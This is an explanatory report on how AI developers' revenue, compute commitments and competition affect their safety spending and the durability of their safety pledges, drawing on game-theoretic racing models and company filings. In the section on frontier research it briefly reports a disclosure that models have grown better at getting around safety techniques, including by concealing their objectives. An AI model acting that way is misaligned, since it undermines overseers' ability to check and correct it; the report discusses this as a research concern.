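# Commercial incentives and AI safety: how business models affect firms' safety funding and the durability of their commitments

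## How AI firms earn money, pay for safety and make safety commitments

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable AI models, sell access to them, and publish promises about how they will prevent the models from causing harm. For example, they promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to forbid certain uses, or to withhold a model until its protections are ready. A *safeguard* is any measure that limits harm from an AI product, such as a test, a filter or a usage restriction. A *safety commitment* is a firm's public statement that it will or will not do something for safety reasons.

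Safety work and safety commitments both cost money. AI firms are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and some don't yet have the revenue to cover it. Does an unsettled business model make a firm's safeguards fragile? Do commitments that a firm made while it was trying to win the public's trust last once it has that trust?

### Who pays

The most familiar source of revenue is the subscription, a flat monthly fee for a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Subscribers often start on a free version. Because the fee is flat, a heavy user can cost the firm more in computing than the user pays.

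Software developers connect their own programs to a model and usually pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Larger companies sign contracts that may cover accounts for their staff, metered use, or both. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that enterprise customers who pay by use provided about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, or roughly 80%.

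AI firms can earn money from advertisers, so that users need not pay. OpenAI now sells advertisements in ChatGPT. Firms also sell to government ministries and armed forces, which buy either the ordinary product or a version adapted to their work.

Some developers do not depend on revenue from their models to survive. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which can pay for AI research from its large profits on search advertising. Google also sells its Gemini models through subscriptions and its cloud business, but the laboratory would not close if those sales were weak for a year. Meta pays for its AI work in much the same way.

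Other firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France, develop open-weight models. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. Since nobody has to pay for the model, these firms earn money by selling hosting, technical support, customization and cloud capacity. Publishing the weights limits the safeguards they can offer, because they cannot monitor or withdraw copies that run on other people's machines.

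### What "unsettled" means in figures

A firm's business is settled when its customers reliably pay more than it spends on serving them and developing the next product. Until then, the firm is still finding out who will pay, how much and for how long, and it needs investors or lenders to cover the difference. By this measure, Google DeepMind has the most settled business of the three main developers, although this depends on Alphabet's managers continuing to want what it makes.

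Anthropic is in between. It became the first major AI laboratory to reach a stock listing, as ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which comes to $81.34 billion and beats the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. (Some reports say more than $100 billion. Even if the banks running the sale took up their whole option on another 147 million shares, the total would be about $93.5 billion, so the lower figure is the safer one.)

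The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's results for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's come from its amended prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI is still a private company, and its results come from journalists who saw documents or spoke to people familiar with them. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects the reports of its revenue, growth and margin. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) relays the *Financial Times*'s figure for its operating loss.

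| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | about $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. The adjusted margin is the operating profit or loss as a percentage of revenue, excluding certain costs, mainly stock-based pay. On that measure, Anthropic made 15 cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI lost $1.09. The revenue gap is probably a little narrower than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

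Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on the measure used. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) traced $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, so the recorded value of its debt rose as the company became more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, looked at cash instead, found that $3.9 billion more had come in than gone out in the first half of the year, and called the company profitable. Cash and operating figures are a much better guide than the net loss to whether a firm can afford its safeguards.

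OpenAI is further from covering its costs. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion for 2025, an operating loss of $20.92 billion, based on audited accounts that the *Financial Times* also verified. The more widely quoted net loss of $38.53 billion includes the effect of another revaluation on paper, in the year the company restructured as a for-profit business.

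Revenue has since grown quickly, and so has spending. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, about 80% above its earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, even though it also expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. Dina relayed these figures in December from The Information, a technology news service. At the start of December, the company was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round and had given investors more time. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Days later, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that managers wanted staff to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of gaining users. The report gives no sign that safety work suffered from this shift between two commercial goals, but it shows how quickly a shortage of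 cash can change a company's priorities.

News about these firms often quotes a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year rather than revenue earned over one. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with a run rate of roughly $50 billion. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four gives $40 billion, and its expected revenue for 2026 is about $35 billion. All three figures can be correct for a fast-growing company. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected earlier press reports that had given a higher run rate. The $20 billion correction is slightly more than Anthropic earned in the first half of the year.

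### Computing bought years ahead

A loss-making AI developer could train fewer models and wait instead of growing, but waiting is difficult because developers buy computing power long before they know how much of it they can sell. New data centres take years to plan and build, and their owners want a customer to sign a contract first. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic's agreements last from one to twenty years. The company owes much of the money whether or not anyone uses its models.

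By the time of its amended prospectus, Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. Press reports from a week earlier gave totals from $542 billion to $750 billion, partly because only some reporters counted chip leases. Many of Anthropic's customers, however, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has been moving some of them to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, but in June 2026 the business remaining under those contracts was about $10.8 billion, roughly 1% of its spending commitments.

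If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in about $68 billion over the following year. That is slightly less than the computing and infrastructure payments due in that year, and it would have salaries to pay as well. Anthropic told investors that to generate the cash for these commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It could absorb a bad year, though not many, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the listing has added to that.

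Firms sign such contracts partly because computing bought under short-term agreements costs more. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to short-term computing, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. It also cannot count on finding capacity later. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with computing, own stakes in it and buy its products, but they also compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that they might put their own needs first.

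OpenAI has made a similar bet from a weaker position. A company presentation from July projected about $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In February OpenAI had told investors about $600 billion, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same spending. The plan assumes that revenue will grow nearly tenfold, from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Because partners finance much of the construction, OpenAI was able to raise its spending projection and lower its projected cash shortfall in the same few months. The partners will still expect payment, which has to come from customers or new investors.

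### How firms pay for safety

Safety spending means the money, staff and computing power that a firm uses mainly to prevent harm rather than to improve the product. It draws on the same resources as the firm's other work. The accounts Zitron published divide OpenAI's costs into serving customers, research and development, sales and marketing, and administration. They don't list safety separately, so outsiders have to estimate its share.

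Much of the cost of safety never appears as spending. An accountant could in principle add up the computing used to filter requests, but a firm also loses income when it turns a customer away or releases a model late. Delay may well be the most costly of these. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A firm that delays its next model can keep selling the current one, so it does not lose that revenue all at once. But its customers have moved quickly to newer models in the past, and if a rival is selling one they may switch to it, since no contract holds them.

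Company law allows firms to accept such losses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the firm as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees have the power to elect most of the board. It is harder to know how much the directors will give up. Mowshowitz, after reading the whole prospectus, thought that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He may be right about the tone, but a document written to sell shares is unlikely to contain promises to forgo income.

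### Four kinds of commitment

Safety commitments differ in whom the firm addresses and in what an outsider could check.

The most detailed safety commitments are *safety frameworks*, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a firm tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A framework may include a *pause commitment*, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. Each firm writes its own framework and can amend it.

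Firms also make *pledges to governments*. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. Firms are easy to compare on such pledges because many of them sign the same public text, but there is usually no penalty for breaking them.

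*Product promises to users* are narrower. OpenAI has promised "answer independence", meaning that advertisements do not influence what ChatGPT says, and several firms tell business customers that they will not train models on their data. These promises can be more legally enforceable than voluntary pledges, because a false statement to customers may count as a deceptive trade practice.

Lastly, firms make *pledges of resources*. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Anthropic's listing brought pledges of shares. Its seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company is putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).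 These pledges are for philanthropy in general, so they count as safety spending only if the money goes to preventing harm from AI. The founders' part would also come from their own wealth, not the company's budget, and the value of the pledges will rise and fall with the share price.

### Durability

A commitment is durable if the firm still keeps it, in substance, after it becomes costly or stops winning trust. A firm that tests its models as promised while testing is cheap and journalists praise it has not yet shown whether its commitment is durable.

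The words "in substance" matter too, because firms seldom simply break a promise. Suppose a developer says it will not release any model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon until a certain filter is working. If it finds that a model has this ability and releases it with no filter, it has broken the commitment. If it first edits the policy to allow a weaker filter and then releases the model, it has rewritten the commitment. It has complied with the policy then in force, but the public is less protected than it was led to expect. If the original wording asked only for "appropriate protections", the commitment was vague from the start, and no outsider could establish a breach. Finally, the test that the policy relies on may become useless, for example because every new model passes it easily, in which case the commitment is outdated and the firm has to replace it.

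It is harder to judge whether a commitment has lasted when the firm has rewritten it. Some revisions fix a rule that no longer made sense, and others remove a rule that had started to hurt the firm, but the firm will describe both as improvements. One way to tell them apart is to compare what the old and new versions would have required of the firm in its situation at the time of the change. If the new version allows a release that the old one would have stopped, and adds no equally strong protection, the commitment did not last.

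There are three main views of how commercial incentives affect AI firms' safety commitments. The first is that commercial pressure weakens safeguards, because a firm that has to grow will keep finding reasons to test less, release sooner and loosen its rules. The second is that commercial success funds and rewards safety, because a prosperous firm has the money to fund research and exercise restraint, and customers prefer products they can trust. The third is that commitments last only when someone outside the firm's management can enforce them, regardless of commercial pressure or success.

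## The view that commercial pressure wears safeguards down

Many people who make this argument used to work on the safeguards. Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, until he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit a month earlier, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. He thought the others had left because they were "sort of individually giving up". Steven Adler, who had led safety research for OpenAI's product launches, called the race to AGI "a very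 risky gamble". He wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that no laboratory had a solution to alignment, and that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time".

Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it had become "more like a product-focused organization". According to NeuronFeed, she also said that Microsoft had released OpenAI's GPT-4 model in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. All four had left the company, as had Zoë Hitzig, who resigned publicly in February 2026, according to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*. Colleagues who were content with OpenAI's choices had less reason to speak up. So the testimony is good evidence that safety staff felt commercial pressure, but weaker evidence of how often that pressure changed a decision.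 Campbell's account of the Bing release is more useful on that question than the general complaints because it describes a specific incident.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, applied the argument to the whole industry. In March 2023 its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reports that the letter had 33,707 signatures by September 2024. It also quotes Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, describing a "race to the bottom that must be stopped".

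Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that "we're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that Anthropic makes things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies. He was answering a question about whether AI coding tools really save time, and his point was that a company under such pressure has no room to fool itself about productivity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, presented the remark as an admission that the company struggles to balance safety with profit. Amodei didn't say that Anthropic had cut a safeguard, although he did call the pressure to survive while keeping the company's values "just incredible".

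Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, came closer to describing how pressure could affect a safeguard. Under the original framework, a dangerous test result could have forced the company to slow down. He wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher relays his account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, including his belief that this pressure did not lead Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

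### Harm that falls on other people

An *externality* is a cost that falls on people outside the firm that causes it. As an invented example, suppose a safeguard costs a firm $800 million, including lost sales, and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls by $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), so society gains $200 million overall. But if the firm would bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost business, its own expected saving is $50 million. A firm that cares only about profit would skip the safeguard unless its share of the harm reached 80%.

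A company can't pay out more than it has, even if a court holds it liable for all the harm it causes. A firm with $20 billion can pay for at most a fifth of a $100 billion accident, and no court could make it pay the other 80%. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, that this gives companies a reason to underweight the worst accidents.

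Competition makes the problem worse by raising the cost of the safeguard. Suppose that $600 million of its $800 million cost is sales lost to a rival while the firm delays its release. Without a rival, customers would wait and the safeguard would cost only $200 million. A firm that bears 30% of the harm, and so saves $300 million by preventing it, would adopt the safeguard if it were alone in the market but skip it if it had a competitor. The lost sales aren't a loss to society in the usual sense, since the rival makes them instead.

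The example leaves out the benefits that a firm doesn't collect. Customers often get more value from a product than they pay for it, and a delay deprives them of that extra value. Choi and colleagues studied a single firm deciding whether to release a possibly unsafe AI system now or test it first. They found that the firm's interests match society's when it bears the same share of the harm as it collects of the benefit. A firm that bears 5% of the harm and collects 5% of the benefit therefore has the right incentives about when to release, so partial liability alone doesn't prove that firms release too early. But when they added a competitor and an advantage for whoever enters the market first, firms could release too early even if the two shares were equal.

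### How a race lowers precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses how safe to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

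After that, only the winner's precautions matter. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works as intended and a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, a measure of how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can stand for the profit a company loses when a rival succeeds first.

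A team that trims its precautions wins slightly more often, but if it wins, disaster is slightly more likely. The teams keep trimming until these two effects balance and none can do better by changing its choice alone, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the balance falls at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. (If that comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.)

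Adding teams to a race reduces safety because a team's cut in precautions does damage only if that team wins. Each team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it risks less by cutting precautions, but doing so still raises its chance of winning by as much as before.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
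| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because teams that know where they stand can judge when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak will drop precautions to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, which means taking hardly any precautions if a rival is right behind. A team that knows nothing has no particular reason to be reckless. Adding teams can lower the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than corner-cutting, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Reducing enmity between teams lowers the danger in every version of the model. With five teams that know nothing, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

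### When restraint is rational

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams race once and cannot make deals. Askell and colleagues argue that two firms will both choose to develop carefully only if each expects to gain more from care than from cutting corners, given how likely it thinks the other is to be careful.

For example, suppose each firm earns 10 if both are careful and 4 if both cut corners. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the other earns 8. A firm that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* expects to earn 10*p* from care and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from cutting corners. Care has the higher expected earnings if *p* is above two thirds. If a fine reduced the 8 to 6, *p* would only have to be above one half. But if a firm that cut corners while its rival was careful won so much of the market that it earned 12, cutting corners would have the higher expected earnings however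 much the firms trusted each other.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, larger gains when every firm is careful, a smaller loss for a firm that is careful alone, a smaller gain for a firm that cuts corners alone, and a worse outcome when every firm cuts corners. A close commercial race increases the gain from cutting corners alone, because a small lead is then worth more. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and buyers make those companies pay for more of the harm from an unsafe product.

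*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racers overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, some firms are acting against their own interests, and correcting their beliefs might help more than changing their incentives.

Real firms also compete repeatedly and can respond to each other, which Askell and colleagues thought should make cooperation easier. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled this with two profit-maximizing firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, they race. When it is moderate, either racing or mutual restraint can be stable, and when it is high, mutual restraint is stable and all-out racing isn't.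 So self-interest alone can sometimes produce restraint, if the firms believe the danger to their own profits is large enough.

Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest models until release, since a firm that breaks a truce can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Information therefore supports restraint in their model, whereas it had the opposite effect in the 2013 one. The 2013 model covered a single race, where a team that knows how far along the teams are can judge when to gamble. When the race continues, the same knowledge lets a firm catch a rival breaking the truce. AI companies release new models every few months, so their situation looks more like the continuing race, and the 2013 result is a poor argument for keeping progress secret.

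### How much of the danger comes from competition

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off on average. Dziuda told UChicago News that they do so "because other firms are racing", and that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

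In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026), Stan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight in June. Competitive pressure could explain this, though critics may call it hypocrisy. A firm trapped in a race would sensibly keep competing while asking for a rule that slows everyone. A firm that wanted a rule to keep out smaller competitors might behave in the same way, so their actions don't show which motive the companies had.

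The model also gives some support to the view that commercial success helps safety. In it, giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms but raises it when there are many.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the effect of the contest for commercial leadership from that of the externality. The calculation covers three firms during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That period lasts 18 months if the firms race and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing they put into research. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for about 65% of the extra risk, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. If the chance is 25%, the contest accounts for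 about 44%, and the externality matters more.

These percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing firms would spend half their computing on research. But the model shows why safety spending may be a poor substitute for slowing down. Making every firm devote a quarter of its computing to safety reduces the risk from 75% to about 54%, while the common rule reduces it to 4%. A firm that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than the rule does, because its rivals slow down only partly.

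*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports tentative laboratory evidence that people respond to their rivals. Paired volunteers repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they weren't. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose the unsafe move just after their opponent had. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe moves, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The volunteers were also playing for themselves, so their choices may differ from those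 of a company with a board and a safety team.

### Why unsettled revenue could make a firm more exposed

A company with large, reliable profits can release a model two months late and report a disappointing quarter, but one that depends on outside money may have to show investors its growth figures during those two months. William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate subcommittee that companies were "raising billions of dollars" to build AGI (Saunders's *Written Testimony*, 2024). Two critics of safety frameworks, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, argued in July 2024 that the investors and computing suppliers behind such projects won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. On this argument, which Gallagher relays, even a firm whose founders care most about safety must maximize profit or lose the resources it needs to compete.

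Early market share is also worth more to a firm that is still looking for its customers. Choi and colleagues point out that an AI assistant learns its user's habits and becomes part of the user's work, which makes switching hard, and that data from users helps a developer improve its model. Google can reach people through products they already use, but a newer firm may never win over customers who sign up with a rival first. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Amodei as saying that if Anthropic stayed on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company".

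Computing contracts leave firms even less room for delay. On the podcast, Amodei imagined buying $1 trillion of computing a year because he expected revenue to match. If revenue came to $800 billion instead, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He gave this as his reason for buying less, so managers have some control over how much of this risk they take. But once they have signed the contracts, a safeguard that delays revenue also makes it harder to pay for the computing.

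Fudenberg and Koh's model offers some indirect support. In the model, mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms put less weight on future profits, and a firm that could run out of cash next year has good reason to put less weight on profits after that.

A firm seeking revenue also tends to change its products often, trying new features, prices and partners to find out what sells. Its safety rules change more slowly, and each experiment can raise a case that their authors didn't foresee. The release of GPT-4 through Bing in India may have been such a case, since a partner gave users access to the model before OpenAI's board had reviewed it.

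### Testing the argument

The argument assumes that safety work slows a release. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety. But some safety work also improves the product. Training on human feedback, for instance, teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests, so a firm would pay for much of it anyway. Being first may also matter less than it does in the models. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that a race to the bottom is less likely if the first firm gains no real advantage. The assumption that safety slows a release is most secure for measures that add nothing a customer would notice, such as waiting for an outside test or withholding a finished model.

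It also assumes that buyers can't see how safe a product is, though they often can for everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. An agency that suffers from such mistakes will pay for a safer chatbot, and competition pushes agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit. The company that supplies the underlying model may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its improvements. A reputation for safety could give it another reason to invest, if customers can tell which firms deserve that reputation.

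Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, for which the assumption is much more plausible. Customers cannot learn from experience how likely a model is to help cause a disaster that has never happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes competing AI firms' attitude to such risks as "we'll deal with it when we get there". Commercial pressure may therefore improve the safeguards that customers notice while weakening those against rare and very large accidents.

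This view also assumes that the harm falls on others, though a bad enough accident would ruin the company that caused it and could harm its managers and their families. That gives them a reason to be careful, but in every racing model described here, a disaster also hurts the firms themselves, and they can still end up racing. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm can't escape the catastrophe by dropping out of the race. Fear for itself will lead a firm to hold back only if doing so makes disaster noticeably less likely, which is doubtful when several rivals are close behind.

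The link between money trouble and weak safeguards has the least evidence. Gan leaves customer payments out of the firms' goals, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, so neither model shows how a firm behaves when it must raise money to survive. Google, whose AI work doesn't depend on outside investors, has faced similar complaints. In February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about new risk evaluations, Google pointed to those for the older model. Google later said it had run additional evaluations and found the update safe to launch. Gallagher suspects the update ran on a new model that Google hadn't yet announced.

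Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in the same month it announced a $30 billion funding round, so it was not short of money. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead", a reason that would apply however much money it had.

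## The view that commercial success pays for safety and rewards it

Anthropic's founders also expected other companies to race ahead, but they concluded that a careful company should compete with them. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, describes the original idea as a laboratory that would prompt its rivals to improve, which required some of the industry's most capable models. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the founders had no clear plan for making money, and reports that the company later found what he called "synergies" between its safety research and selling to businesses.

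### Frontier research needs frontier money

Some dangers appear only in the most capable models. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's disclosure to investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. A researcher who has only a weaker model can't study that behavior properly or test a defense against it. Examining a model's internal workings also requires its weights, which the leading American developers keep private for their best models.

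Training such models costs billions of dollars, far more than charities spend on AI safety. Charitable funding can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund, a large source of AI safety grants, closed in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Anthropic, by contrast, attracted investors despite its legal duty to weigh the public benefit. It raised $26 billion in a private sale of shares on top of its record listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

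By selling a model, a developer also learns how people misuse it. Kahn describes a "threat intelligence" group at Anthropic that investigates suspicious users. The group found Chinese hackers using Claude to break into critical infrastructure networks in Vietnam, and North Korean fraudsters using it to get technology jobs at American companies.

This argument is weakened by the fact that a careful firm adds another competitor to the race. In the 2013 racing model described earlier, adding a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60% when no team knows anyone's capability, maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1. This result assumes the fifth team behaves like the rest. A careful entrant makes the world safer only if its research and example reduce the danger more than its presence increases it.

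Anthropic's plans make this a serious objection. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on using AI to build better AI. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler was reporting colleagues' opinions, and other safety researchers still work at Anthropic, but the revenue that pays for their research comes from making AI more capable.

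Safety researchers also do not all have to work for companies that sell frontier models. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and examine its models. They could do some of the research without starting another competitor, although they would need the company's permission.

### The race to the top

Anthropic responds to the charge that it speeds up the AI race by arguing that it changes how its rivals compete. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show that a firm can build AI carefully and still succeed, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". In this *race to the top*, a safety-minded firm that does well commercially pushes its rivals to match its standards.

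Rivals could have several reasons to follow. A firm loses sales if it lacks a safeguard that customers expect, and it loses staff if researchers prefer to work for a more careful employer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Jan Leike joined them soon after resigning from OpenAI himself. A working example also makes regulation easier, because a company would struggle to convince a legislature that a safeguard is impossible when a profitable competitor already uses it.

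The best evidence concerns safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It later said it had hoped the policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones and make its own staff treat safeguards as launch requirements. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which have served as a foundation for regulation, including in California.

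But rivals might have published similar frameworks without Anthropic. Dubach objects that shared pressure from regulators could also explain the similarity. The Seoul pledges support his point, since companies made them to governments. Anthropic may still deserve credit for giving governments an example of what to ask for. It would be stronger evidence of a race to the top if rivals had copied measures that cost much more than publishing a framework, that customers could see, and that no government had requested.

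Imitation can also lower safety standards. GovAI was concerned that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If rivals do follow the leader, a leader that relaxes its rules does more damage than an ordinary firm that does the same.

### Lawsuits, insurers and customers

If carelessness were expensive enough, AI companies might be careful whether or not their rivals admired them for it. People who expect safety to become a business often compare it with cybersecurity. As data breaches grew more costly, companies paid more for protection, and firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by selling it. Lawsuits, fines and nervous investors could create a similar demand for safe AI. A firm that sells safety also finds out quickly whether its product works, because dissatisfied customers stop paying, whereas a charity may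 hear from its donors only once a year.

Legal pressure has coincided with changes to some products. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualized images of real people, including children. xAI first answered journalists with an automated message that dismissed the press, and introduced technical restrictions after California's attorney general opened an investigation. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, announced new safety features after families sued over teenagers' suicides. In both cases the protections came only after the harm, which was visible and had identifiable victims, making it easier for a court or regulator to act.

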